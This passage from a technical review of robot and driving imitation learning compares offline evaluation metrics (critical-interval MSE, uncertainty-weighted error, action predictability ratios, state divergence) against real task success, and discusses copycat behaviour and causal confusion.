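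4. **Taking the median.** The final score is a median over the validation set, so a few badly matched recordings can't dominate it.

Let $\hat a_{t|s}$ be the action that the policy predicts at step $s$ for step $t$, and let $a_t$ be the recorded action. In outline, for a marked interval $I$,

$$\bar a_t = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} w_h\, \hat a_{t|t-h}, \qquad e_I = \min_{P} \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(t,t') \in P} \big\| \bar a_t - a_{t'} \big\|^2, \qquad \text{CI-MSE} = \operatorname{median}_I\, e_I$$

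The weights $w_h$ add up to 1. $P$ is a pairing that runs through the interval in order, with $t$ and $t'$ never more than $W$ steps apart.

The second step matters because smoothing can change which policy is best. When Huang and colleagues ran four policies on a real arm that arranges a computer mouse, the policies ranked differently with temporal ensembling than with unsmoothed chunks. An offline score that ignores smoothing would give the same ranking in both cases.

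### Twenty-seven simulated policies

The main test used a simulator with 12 tasks that the policies had seen in training. Each policy had 20 trials per task, or 240 in all, so a success rate near 20% has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. Across 27 policies, CI-MSE had a rank correlation of -0.87 with success, against -0.61 for raw MSE. (The published results list one policy under two headings. Counting it once gives -0.85 and -0.60.)

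Each family of policies varies one design choice at a time, which helps to distinguish a useful metric from one that correlates with success only because of a common cause. The published scores give the following rank correlations within each family.

| What varies | Policies | Raw MSE | CI-MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 5 | -1.00 | -1.00 |
| Amount of training data | 5 | +0.90 | -0.70 |
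| Fine-tuning method | 6 | -0.77 | -0.94 |
| Size of the action head | 5 | -0.70 | -0.70 |
| Pretrained backbone | 4 | -0.40 | -1.00 |
| Architecture | 3 | -0.50 | -1.00 |

Raw MSE ranked the policies in the data family almost exactly backwards. As the share of training data rose from 20% to 100%, success rose from 10.8% to 18.8%, but raw MSE also rose by 8%, while CI-MSE fell by 4%. This reversal is not a general rule, since error fell as the data grew on Cowling's arm. The four larger datasets produced success rates between 17.5% and 20.0%, too close to order reliably with 240 trials each. But the policy trained on the least data had a clearly lower success rate than the others in its family, even though its raw error was the lowest of all 27 policies.

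The data family accounts for much of CI-MSE's overall advantage over raw MSE. Across the 22 policies outside that family, the correlations are -0.88 for CI-MSE and -0.77 for raw MSE, a difference less than half as large as the gap across all policies.

Selection regret also depends on particular policies. Selecting by raw MSE would have yielded the policy trained on 20% of the data, which succeeded 10.8% of the time. Selecting by CI-MSE would have yielded $\pi_{0.5}$, the best of the 27 at 53.3%. Regret is 42.5 points for raw MSE and zero for CI-MSE. But $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded almost twice as often as any other policy, so one lucky choice could account for the whole difference. If $\pi_{0.5}$ is left out, regret is still 18 points for raw MSE and about 1 for CI-MSE. If the data family is left out too, both metrics lead to the same choice.

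Huang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.30 for the improvement in rank correlation. They calculated it by resampling the rollouts, so it accounts for chance variation in the trials but not for the choice of policies. The improvement could be much smaller for a different set of policies that has no family like the data family.

### Real arms and unfamiliar conditions

On a real arm, Huang and colleagues tested Diffusion Policy on four tasks, in new environments and with new objects. For each task they compared four policies, trained on 4, 8, 16 or 32 combinations of object and environment. Each policy had ten trials in each of eight environments or with each of eight objects. They graded the outcomes and converted them into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a policy gains points when its rollout ends better than another policy's. Their published scores give these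 rank correlations with the ratings:

| Task | What was new | Raw MSE | CI-MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour water | environment | -0.80 | -1.00 |
| Pour water | object | -1.00 | -1.00 |
| Arrange mouse | environment | -0.80 | -1.00 |
| Arrange mouse | object | -0.20 | -0.40 |
| Fold towel | environment | +0.60 | -0.40 |
| Fold towel | object | 0.00 | -1.00 |
| Unplug charger | environment | +0.40 | +0.40 |
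| Unplug charger | object | -0.60 | -0.60 |

CI-MSE did better in five rows and tied in three. Each correlation comes from only four policies, and a metric unrelated to success would rank four policies perfectly one time in 24, so a single row is weak evidence. The consistent direction across rows is stronger evidence.

CI-MSE clearly failed on the unplugging task in new environments. The policy with the lowest CI-MSE, trained on only four combinations, was by far the worst on the robot. It also had the lowest raw MSE. For unplugging and towel folding, different people recorded the training and validation demonstrations. A policy can then have a high error because it moves like the training operator rather than the validation operator, and restricting the error to critical moments doesn't remove this difference in style.

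Huang and colleagues also tested distribution shift in the simulator, using validation and rollout conditions that differed from training. They placed objects outside the training area, replaced backgrounds and table textures, and left five skills out of training. They conclude that CI-MSE still correlates better than raw MSE under several of these shifts. In each case the validation demonstrations came from the same shifted conditions as the rollouts, so a developer who has only the original recordings can't use the metric to predict performance in a new kitchen.

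### What the marked intervals leave out

Like any action error, CI-MSE penalizes valid actions that differ from the operator's, and restricting the error to critical moments may make this worse. If the operator grasps a mug by the handle and the policy grasps it by the rim, the non-critical frames no longer dilute the difference in the average.

Huang and colleagues also consider CI-MSE less suitable for tasks that require long-term planning. A robot may grasp each ingredient perfectly but add them to a bowl in the wrong order. CI-MSE gives the policy no opportunity to make that mistake, because it scores each grasp from recorded images in which the operator has followed the right order so far.

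The annotation rules exclude some failures by design. If the operator tries a grasp several times, the model marks only the last attempt, so the score gives little information about how a policy recovers from a miss. The score also excludes the initiation failures on Cowling's arm, because they happen before any marked interval begins.

Dependence on the annotator seems a smaller problem, at least for short tasks. One version of the procedure shows Gemini 2.5 Pro a labelled example video, while another assigns each recording to a separate AI agent that gets written rules but no example. Shifting the intervals by up to 40% of their length barely changed the correlation, but larger shifts reduced it. This fits the arithmetic for policies A and B, where a loose marking works as long as it includes the decisive steps. Shifting the intervals doesn't test what happens when an annotator misunderstands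 the task and marks the wrong event.

### Weighting by uncertainty in driving

Driving data are similarly imbalanced, since most frames show an uneventful road. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) gives more weight to frames on which the network is uncertain, so nobody has to mark the important moments.

They estimate uncertainty by Monte Carlo dropout. The network processes the same frame $K$ times, each time with a different random selection of its units switched off. If the $K$ predicted actions nearly agree, their variance $u_i$ is small, and if they scatter, it is large. The uncertainty-weighted error (UWE) is

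$$\text{UWE} = \sum_{m} \beta_m \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^{\gamma}\; \ell_m\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\, a_i\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded frames, each $\ell_m$ is an ordinary error such as the absolute or squared difference from the expert's action, $\gamma$ sets how strongly uncertainty counts, and the $\beta_m$ weight the different errors.

Aich and colleagues tested UWE on 82 driving models in CARLA, a driving simulator, over 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. Their main measure of performance was the driving score, the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. UWE had a Pearson correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, against 0.61 for the best earlier offline metric. Two metrics that Codevilla, Lopez and colleagues found promising in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) reached only 0.22 and 0.56. Measuring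 uncertainty by the disagreement between separately trained networks, which takes more computation, raised UWE's correlation to 0.80.

The gain of 0.08 is modest, because a correlation near 0.65 would have a standard error of about 0.06 even if all 82 models were independent. Many were checkpoints from the same training run, or the same network with 10%, 20% or 30% of its units switched off during driving.

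The weighting also gives little penalty to a policy that is confidently wrong. For example, a policy that always drives through a certain kind of red light has low variance on those frames, so its errors there count for little. Taking the weights from one fixed network and applying them to every policy would mostly fix this. Aich and colleagues tried this as a sensitivity check and got correlations of 0.67 and 0.73, depending on how long the fixed network had trained. The metric therefore works about as well when the weights only identify difficult frames, and a policy's uncertainty about its own actions seems to add little.

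Aich and colleagues also tested small physical vehicles. On short courses with traffic lights and moving toys as obstacles, uncertainty-weighted action error correlated best with every performance measure. On longer outdoor routes, it correlated best with success rate, but plain action error correlated better with the driving score. They leave full-sized vehicles to future work.

### Tuning and independent tests

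Huang and colleagues used $H = 8$ and $W = 1$, the best values in a sweep over the same simulated policies, so the correlation of -0.87 is probably somewhat optimistic. Tuning can't explain the whole improvement, though, because the correlation was still -0.80 without temporal ensembling, and every setting in the sweep beat raw MSE. The real-arm tests used the same $H$ and $W$ on new policies, which makes them a partial check, although the range of chunk steps scored was different.

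The uncertainty metric is harder to judge because Aich and colleagues describe its weights $\beta_m$ as "optimized" without saying on which data. If they chose the weights to maximise correlation on the same 82 models, some of the 0.08 gain would come from fitting the weights to those models. Scoring new models with the published weights would show whether the gain holds.

Fixing the definition of critical frames before computing any scores with it takes little work. The Fontaine blog's *Pre-reg* (2026) did this, then rescored four robot-model entries and a simple baseline that copies the robot's current position. Their ranking didn't change. The definition was broad, covering 65% of frames, and there were no rollouts to compare with, so the exercise tests whether the ranking depends on the weighting but doesn't show which weighting predicts success.

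The only independent comparison of CI-MSE with task success is small, and it found no gain over raw MSE. On the Hugging Face page *MolmoAct2 × SO-100 sim*, Kavin60606 scored 13 checkpoints of one vision-language-action model on a simulated cube-lifting task, with 30 rollouts each. Raw MSE had a rank correlation of -0.90 with success, and full CI-MSE had one of -0.81. Intervals from the simulator and from Gemini gave similar results, so poor annotation was not the reason. The checkpoint ranked best by each metric tied for the highest success rate, 57%.

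Thirteen checkpoints are too few to show that CI-MSE is worse than raw MSE, and these differed mainly in how long they had trained. In Huang and colleagues' own results, both metrics ranked such checkpoints perfectly, so CI-MSE could not improve on raw MSE. A more informative replication would vary the amount of data or the pretrained backbone, since raw MSE did worst in those comparisons.

No other group appears to have published a test of the uncertainty metric, and results for a different driving metric suggest that one is needed. In Aich and colleagues' experiments, the PDM score, which combines collisions, progress and comfort in a short simulation, correlated less strongly than UWE with driving performance. Yet *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between a version of that score and closed-loop driving performance across eight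 other methods.

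## Action predictability and copycat behaviour

Recorded observations often reveal what the demonstrator was already doing. The change between two camera frames shows how fast the arm was moving, and the joint positions show roughly where the last command sent it. Since people rarely change what they are doing within a thirtieth of a second, a policy can achieve low action error, even on held-out demonstrations, by inferring the previous action and repeating it. In a rollout, the previous action is the policy's own, so a policy that relies on this shortcut may keep doing whatever it is already doing.

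### Mistaking an effect for a cause

Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking very accurately from the light. But on the road, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so the network never starts braking. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to use the pedestrian ahead to decide when to brake, and it drives well.

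Held-out demonstrations can't expose this mistake, because the light and the brake go together in those recordings too. Exposing it takes an intervention, such as switching on the light by hand and checking whether the expert brakes. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the starting state, which is usually possible in a laboratory, and use the results to decide which inputs to hide from the policy.

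De Haan and colleagues also created the problem deliberately in simulated control tasks and Atari games by giving some networks the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the games, this input was a small number printed on the screen. All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the validation loss and the reward.

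The same pattern can appear without a deliberately added clue. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks to drive in the game Grand Theft Auto V. The network that received the car's past positions had a better validation perplexity (0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But it needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision figures varied widely.

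A policy can develop a similar fault without any history. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019), the policy receives a single camera image and the car's current speed. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary in the next frame, so the network learns to associate low speed with not accelerating. After stopping at a red light, it may never set off again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. (The initiation failures on Cowling's arm look much the same.)

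Codevilla and colleagues attributed a failure to inertia if the car stood still, with no throttle applied, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such episodes rose as the training data increased from 2 to 100 hours. Extra hours of ordinary driving contain the same association between standing still and staying still, so training on them doesn't teach the network to ignore it.

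As a partial remedy, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed, which encourages it to rely on image cues instead of the speedometer. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

Copycat behaviour is causal confusion in which the misleading input is the policy's own previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) explains it with a traffic light example. Suppose a driver brakes for the first 300 frames of a 600-frame recording and accelerates for the rest. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only on the frame where the driver first accelerates, so its error rate is 0.17%. In a rollout, the policy repeats its own previous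 action instead, so it keeps braking and never moves.

In this example, one error in $T$ frames gives $T\varepsilon = 1$, so the success rate guaranteed by the earlier bound for pass-or-fail tasks is zero. Measuring error only on the ten frames around the change of light would raise the error rate to 10%, which is easier to notice. But a policy that was harmlessly early or late by two frames would score worse.

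Wen and colleagues expect copying when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the observations make past actions easy to recover. Both conditions are common in robotics. One of their simulated walkers fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same action and stayed straight when it should have bent. Some of their simulated "half-cheetahs" never left their resting position.

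### Longer histories and lower error

Leaving out past observations would prevent some copying, but policies often need them. A single image doesn't show how fast another car is moving, or what is behind a robot's arm. Wen and colleagues removed velocities from the observations in six simulated control tasks and compared policies that received one frame with policies that received two. The second frame raised the average reward in five of the six tasks, even though the two-frame policies showed signs of copying.

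Held-out error was nevertheless misleading about which two-frame policy was best. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, ordinary behaviour cloning had a mean squared error of 0.00089 on held-out demonstrations. A version trained to discard information about the previous action had an error more than ten times as high, at 0.0095, but its average reward was 683, compared with 293 for ordinary behaviour cloning.

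Agarwal, Wei and colleagues at MIT found a similar conflict in diffusion policies, a current method. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), they trained close to 200 policies with different context lengths, meaning the number of recent observations each policy receives. For one network design, trained on 50 demonstrations of robomimic's nut task, they compared the loss of every saved checkpoint with its success rate. As the context grew to 20 frames, training loss, validation loss and success rate all tended to fall.

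This analysis rests on one training run per setting, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that it may be noisy. It also covers a single task and a design that coped relatively badly with long contexts. In the wider study, a design that could attend to each past frame separately did better. With 200 demonstrations, its loss of success on the nut task was too small to distinguish from chance. On tasks in which the robot had to remember where an object started, longer contexts raised success substantially once there were enough demonstrations. (Each success rate comes from 200 simulated trials, but it is also the highest among up to 13 checkpoints, so small differences mean little.)

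When long-context policies failed, loss of earlier information seldom seemed to be the cause. In one task, the robot pushes a block to the centre of the table and then back to the side it came from. With only 24 demonstrations, long-context policies often failed to complete the pushing, but those that completed it usually returned the block to the correct side. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that long-context policies overfit when demonstrations are scarce, and then drift into unfamiliar states.

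According to an experiment in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026), data scarcity can't be the whole explanation. A scripted expert, designed to move somewhat like a person, generated fresh demonstrations throughout training, so the policy had no fixed dataset to overfit. Even so, adding past states to the policy's input lowered both the flow-matching loss and the action error, and could reduce task success. Park and Levine leave the cause open. The policies may have copied their previous actions, or a longer input may give a rollout more ways to differ from the training data.

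The two studies differ in their tasks, networks and inputs, so they don't establish whether enough data would remove the problem on a real arm. In both, held-out error is a poor basis for choosing a context length, because a longer history tends to lower the error whether or not the robot performs the task better.

### The ratio and where it comes from

Researchers have checked whether a policy copies its past actions by measuring how predictable its actions are once it is in control. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) does this in three steps.

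1. They run the policy, then train a small neural network to predict each of its actions from the action before. The small network receives no observations.
2. They compute this network's mean squared error on rollouts kept out of its training. Call the result $e_{\pi}$.
3. They repeat the procedure on the expert's demonstrations to obtain $e_{\pi^*}$.

The action predictability ratio is then

$$R = \frac{e_{\pi^*}}{e_{\pi}}$$

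If $R$ is above 1, the policy's actions are easier to predict from its past actions than the expert's are, which Torne and colleagues interpret as copycat behaviour. If $R$ is 1, they are equally predictable, and if $R$ is below 1, the policy's actions are harder to predict.

The main text of the paper defines the ratio with one past action, but its appendix uses 15, which can give a different result. For example, if an operator moves an arm at a steady speed that varies between demonstrations, one past position target shows where the arm is but not its speed, while two or more show both. Ratios are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of past actions.

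The measure goes back to Wen and colleagues, who predicted actions from nine past actions and took the logarithm of the ratio, so that equal predictability gives 0 instead of 1. Torne and colleagues also credit Seo and colleagues' *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information* (2023). Its method, Past Action Leakage Regularization, penalises leaked information during training. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) say the method is meant to prevent the imitator from overfitting to leaked past information.

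In a related remedy from Wen and colleagues, part of the network condenses the observations into features, and a second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from them. Training also adjusts the features to make that prediction less accurate. The adversary receives the current action as well, so removing information that the current action already reveals about the previous one wouldn't make its predictions worse. The features therefore lose mainly the information about the past that isn't useful for choosing the current action.

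Their published errors give the following ratios for four of the six tasks, without the logarithm. The reward is a share of the expert's.

| Task | Ratio, ordinary cloning | Reward | Ratio, copying suppressed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3.3 | 61% | 1.8 | 94% |
| Walker2D | 5.4 | 24% | 0.8 | 53% |
| Hopper | 8.0 | 16% | 3.8 | 61% |
| Humanoid | 38 | 11% | 5.2 | 14% |

With ordinary cloning, reward is lower on those of these tasks where the ratio is higher, and Wen and colleagues report an inverse correlation over all six. But the tasks differ in difficulty. On Humanoid, even DAgger with 500,000 expert labels earned only 16% of the expert's reward, so copying can't be the only reason for the low score. A correlation across tasks also doesn't help a developer choose between policies for one task.

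Comparisons within a task are more useful. Suppressing the copying lowered predictability and raised the reward in all six tasks. But the size of the improvement was hard to predict from the ratio. On Humanoid, the ratio fell by a factor of seven but the reward barely changed.

### Past-token prediction

Torne and colleagues computed the ratio for policies that received 16 frames of history on three robomimic tasks. Regression policies had ratios above 1, as the earlier work would suggest. Diffusion policies had ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.1, so their actions seemed to depend too little on the past.

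The proposed remedy, past-token prediction, trains the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, which requires it to retain information about what it has done. Torne and colleagues trained diffusion policies to predict the actions for none, about half or all of the past frames. The more past actions a policy predicted, the closer its ratio came to 1 and the more often it succeeded.

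The success rates, averaged over three training runs, show how much the method changed performance. "PTP" stands for past-token prediction. The last row is a longer version of robomimic's nut task in which the robot must remember where the nut started.

| Task | Diffusion: no history | History | History + PTP | Regression: no history | History | History + PTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut | 79% | 17% | 89% | 19% | 78% | 74% |
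| Hanging a tool | 51% | 0% | 75% | 14% | 40% | 41% |
| Hammer | 60% | 0% | 67% | 48% | 51% | 63% |
| Nut, with memory | 12% | 3% | 93% | 0% | 89% | 90% |

Past-token prediction trains the policy to predict past actions, so a higher ratio is close to a direct result of the training objective. The results therefore do not show that raising the ratio improved success, or that diffusion policies failed because their ratio was too low. Success could have risen for another reason, such as better use of the images. The ratio and the success rate would then share a cause, as action error and success did when Cowling increased the number of demonstrations.

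The regression results count against a simple link between the ratio and success. On the first three tasks in the table, regression policies with history had ratios above 1, the supposed sign of copying, but they succeeded more often than regression policies without history. On the nut task, a developer who removed the history because of the high ratio would have cut the success rate from 78% to 19%.

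Success on the memory task depends on recalling where the nut was many steps earlier, which has little to do with how well one action predicts the next. Past-token prediction raised the diffusion policy's success rate from 3% to 93%, and it seems more likely to have done so by preserving that memory than by making successive actions more predictable.

Two further experiments by Torne and colleagues somewhat favour their account. Giving a diffusion policy its previous 16 actions as inputs didn't help unless it also had to predict them. On PushT, applying past-token prediction to the part of the network that generates actions worked as well as applying it to the whole network, while applying it only to the part that processes images did much worse. Both results support past-token prediction as a training method, but they don't establish that the ratio is the reason it works.

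### The MIT replication

Agarwal and colleagues revisited the method and found a less consistent benefit. The original Diffusion Policy code already predicts past actions, and so did all of their basic long-context policies, some of which performed badly. When they retrained policies without past-action prediction, the long-context ones did clearly worse on the nut task and the pushing task with the usual number of demonstrations. With half as many demonstrations, results were similar with or without it. They conclude that the benefit of predicting past actions, by itself, is unclear.

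To save time and memory, Torne and colleagues first train the network's image encoder on short histories, then freeze it and train the rest of the policy on long ones. They report that freezing doesn't harm performance, but don't credit it with any of the improvement. Agarwal and colleagues found that it did contribute. On most of their tasks, though not the pushing task, freezing the encoder and predicting past actions seemed to depend on each other for their effect.

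This doesn't overturn the original comparison. By default, Torne and colleagues froze the encoder both with and without past-token prediction, so freezing alone can't explain the difference, though the difference may depend on it. The MIT group also used another kind of network, because a larger version of the transformer from the original study often failed in their tests. Some of the very low success rates without past-token prediction may therefore reflect a weak network design. The MIT group doesn't report action predictability ratios, so it's unknown whether freezing the encoder changes the ratio as well as success.

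A better test of whether the ratio matters would change it while leaving the trained policy alone. Sample selection, a further use of past-token prediction at run time, comes close. The policy generates several candidate action sequences, each of which includes a reconstruction of the actions already taken. The robot then executes the candidate with the most accurate reconstruction:

$$\hat a^{*} = \arg\min_{\hat a} \sum_{\tau=t-k}^{t-1} \left\| \hat a_\tau - a_\tau \right\|^2$$

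where $a_\tau$ is the action the robot actually took at step $\tau$, $\hat a_\tau$ is the candidate's reconstruction of it, and $k$ is the number of past steps compared. Torne and colleagues found that choosing among five candidates improved success by about 5% on three hard tasks, with policies trained on a limited computing budget.

Agarwal and colleagues found no significant improvement. Success went from 175 to 176 of 200 trials on the nut task and from 188 to 190 of 200 on a version of PushT. The margins of error on these differences are about 6 and 5 percentage points, so a gain of the size originally reported is still possible. Policies that already succeed this often also have little room to improve. Both groups report success rates for this comparison but not the corresponding ratios. A more direct experiment would smooth a trained policy's output, or add noise to it, and then measure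 both the ratio and the success rate.

### Policies that the ratio misjudges

A few invented policies show what the ratio responds to. Suppose the actions are single numbers with variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $r$ between one action and the next. The best linear prediction from one past action then has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2(1 - r^2)$, so

$$R = \frac{\sigma_*^2\,(1 - r_*^2)}{\sigma^2\,(1 - r^2)}$$

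where the stars mark the expert's values. A policy can raise the ratio either by making its successive actions more alike or simply by moving less.

| Policy | Ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Never moves | unbounded | fails |
| Replays a randomly chosen demonstration without using the cameras | about 1 | almost always fails |
| Acts like the expert, with a small jitter | 0.35 | may always succeed |

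The motionless policy always takes the same next action, so the small network predicts it perfectly and $e_\pi$ is zero. The enormous ratio correctly shows that something is wrong but doesn't show the cause, because a policy that has learned to repeat itself would produce the same ratio as one that can't recognise the scene in a dim room.

A blind replay policy repeats the actions of some demonstration in each rollout, so its actions are exactly as predictable as the expert's, and the ratio of its predictability to the expert's is a perfect 1. The arm reaches for the ball where it was in that demonstration, so the policy fails unless the ball happens to be there again.

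**The jittery policy.** Let the expert's actions have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, so that $e_{\pi^*} = 1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$. The policy follows the expert but adds independent noise with a variance of 0.1 to each action. Its actions have a variance of 1.1 and the same covariance of 0.95 from one step to the next, so

$$e_\pi = 1.1 - \frac{0.95^2}{1.1} \approx 0.280, \qquad R \approx \frac{0.0975}{0.280} \approx 0.35$$

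If the actions are positions in centimetres, the jitter is typically about 3 mm, so a gripper that can tolerate a 1 cm error will still pick up the ball. With 15 past actions instead of one, the small network could average out some of the noise, and the ratio would be about 0.39.

The effect of jitter grows with the control rate. A robot that acts more often has more similar successive actions, so the expert's prediction error shrinks while the noise stays the same. With a correlation of 0.999, noise with a variance of only 0.01 would reduce the ratio to about 0.09. A ratio of a tenth, like those of some diffusion policies, could therefore come from a tremor that hardly matters. (Those particular policies did fail, so their problem was probably more serious.)

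Unsteady actions can also be a symptom of a problem that hurts task performance. In another MIT task, the robot has to grasp a brick, move it to the centre and later return it. Agarwal and colleagues saw policies with only four frames of history switch back and forth between stages of the task, which made the arm jerk, collide with things and miss its grasp. Such a policy would probably have a low ratio too, so the ratio can't distinguish it from one that merely trembles.

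Separate faults can cancel out in the average. Suppose a policy stays still in 65% of its rollouts and behaves like the jittery policy in the others. Its average prediction error is $0.35 \times 0.280 \approx 0.098$, almost the same as the expert's, so its ratio is about 1. Computing the ratio for each rollout would reveal the problem, as would watching two or three rollouts.

### Using the ratio as a diagnosis

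The ratio describes how a policy's movements differ from the expert's. A developer can check for stalls and repeated movements if it is well above 1, or for jitter and indecision if it is well below 1. If the policy is failing, the ratio could also help the developer choose between removing information about past actions, as Wen and colleagues do, and training the policy to retain it, as Torne and colleagues do. If the policy is succeeding, the regression results suggest leaving it unchanged.

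Some tests for copying don't require measuring how predictable a policy's actions are in rollouts. Wen and colleagues trained a network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features and the current action. On Hopper, the network's error was 0.00038 with features from ordinary behaviour cloning, compared with 0.0050 with the current action alone, so the features clearly contained much more information about the past. A developer can run this test on recordings alone, but it shows only that the policy could copy. Results from one task are also too little evidence that the test predicts success.

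Driving planners can score well on recorded data by extending the car's current motion. Zhou and colleagues propose a benchmark that gives a planner the same second of past motion with several different destinations, such as the next left turn or the road straight ahead. A planner that only extrapolates will keep going in the usual direction. This test comes closer to the brake-light experiment than the ratio does, because it changes a true cause of the driver's action while keeping the misleading clue fixed.

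The ratio has a practical weakness as a substitute for the success rate because it still requires rollouts. A developer can compute $e_{\pi^*}$ from the demonstrations, but measuring $e_\pi$ means running the robot and putting the ball back each time, and the developer could count how often the ball reaches the basket during the same runs. The ratio may be much less noisy than the success rate, though, since ten rollouts provide thousands of actions but only ten yes-or-no outcomes.

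## State comparisons, action sensitivity and value estimates

Action error and the action predictability ratio describe a policy's actions but not their effect on the arm and the ball. Other proxies try to account for those effects without anyone judging whether the policy's real rollouts succeeded. Developers can compare the states the policy and the expert visit, test how the policy's actions change when the instruction changes, or estimate the policy's chance of success from runs of other policies.

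### Distances between visited states

If a reward depends only on the current state and action, a policy that produces nearly the same mix of states and actions as the expert must earn nearly the same reward, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Let $\rho_\pi$ be the distribution of state-action pairs over the $T$ steps of a rollout. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. If a successful run earns one point at the moment of success, then

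$$|S(\pi) - S(\pi^*)| \;\le\; T \cdot \text{TV}(\rho_\pi, \rho_{\pi^*}).$$

*Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (2021) uses a similar bound in which later rewards count for less. Guaranteeing a success rate within 10 percentage points of the expert's on a 300-step task would require a total variation (TV) distance below 1/3,000. TV is also impractical to measure from samples. Two arm positions are almost never exactly equal, so two finite samples of continuous states share no states and appear completely different.

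The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by taking into account how far apart the states are. Given $n$ states $x_i$ from the policy and $n$ states $y_i$ from the expert, it pairs them off as cheaply as possible and averages the distances:

$$W = \min_{\sigma} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\| x_i - y_{\sigma(i)} \big\|$$

where $\sigma$ is a way of pairing the two lists.

The earlier red ball example shows the advantage of Wasserstein distance over action error. The policy that always passes on the left and the policy that takes the average path had the same mean absolute error. Their gripper positions differ from the operator's only during the short ambiguous part, which adds at most 0.33 cm to either policy's Wasserstein distance. But the average-path policy hits the ball. Suppose the ball always starts in the same place, and the collision pushes it 15 cm away for the second half of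 the run. Each of those later states is then at least 15 cm from every demonstrated state, so the average-path policy's Wasserstein distance is at least 7.5 cm.

This only works if the state includes the ball's position. A policy that blindly replays demonstrations almost always fails, even though its joint positions have almost the same distribution as the operator's. Even with the ball included, a policy can fail while staying close to the demonstrations. For example, an arm that carries the green ball to the basket but never lets go can stay within a few centimetres of demonstrated states throughout. Averaging over the run also discards the order of events. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) shows that, for a broad family of divergences, the divergence between average state-action distributions is never larger than that between distributions of whole trajectories,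 and can be smaller.

### Choosing training settings without a reward

Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer fixes before training. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) tested whether a developer who can't observe the true reward can use a proxy to choose hyperparameters. Five of their nine simulated tasks involved making a body walk, run or hop. The other four involved making a robot hand turn a pen, move an object, open a door or hammer a nail.

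They trained policies with three algorithms. One was behaviour cloning. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier learns to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's, and the policy earns a reward for fooling it. Primal Wasserstein imitation learning trains the policy to reduce an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance. For each algorithm and task, Hussenot and colleagues tried 100 settings with five random seeds, which makes 13,500 training runs. They then simulated a developer who can afford to try 25 settings and keeps the policy with the best proxy score, and they looked up the reward that this policy earned. They repeated the simulation 100 times and compared four proxies:

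- **Action error** was the mean squared error on demonstrated states.
- **State divergence** was the Wasserstein distance between demonstrated states and those in ten rollouts, after rescaling each coordinate to a standard deviation of 1.
- **Random network distillation** trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, randomly initialised network on the demonstrations. Its error tends to be larger on unfamiliar inputs, so a large error during rollouts suggests that the policy has left the demonstrated region.
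- **Imitation return** was the total reward in a rollout under the reward function that the algorithm had inferred from the demonstrations.

State divergence worked best for all three algorithms. Using it to select both the algorithm and the settings produced policies that earned, on average, about as much reward as the demonstrator in both groups of tasks. Action error did worse, although the policies it was used to select reached at least 75% of the demonstrator's score for some combinations of algorithm and task. It also favoured behaviour cloning even where another algorithm was better, probably because behaviour cloning minimises action error directly. Random network distillation did well on the walking tasks but less well with the robot hand.

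The imitation return was usually a worse proxy than action error, even though it comes from an attempt to recover the expert's goal. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines inverse reinforcement learning as recovering a reward whose best policy imitates the expert. That reward may differ from the expert's true one. For example, rewards for holding the gripper over the basket and for having the ball in the basket could both fit the end of every ball demonstration, but an empty gripper would earn the first reward in full. Hussenot and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the adversarial algorithm, which is that its classifier keeps changing during training, so returns from different runs or different moments in a run aren't on the same scale.

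A developer could instead choose the settings on a similar task with a known reward. In these experiments, choosing them by state divergence on the actual task worked better than transferring them, even from all the other tasks in the same group.

These results may not carry over to a camera-based arm. The policies and the distance calculation both used complete numerical states, and the demonstrator for the walking tasks was a trained network, which is probably more consistent than a person. Like the action predictability ratio, state divergence requires rollouts, so it is most useful when nobody can write down a success criterion, as with a style of walking.

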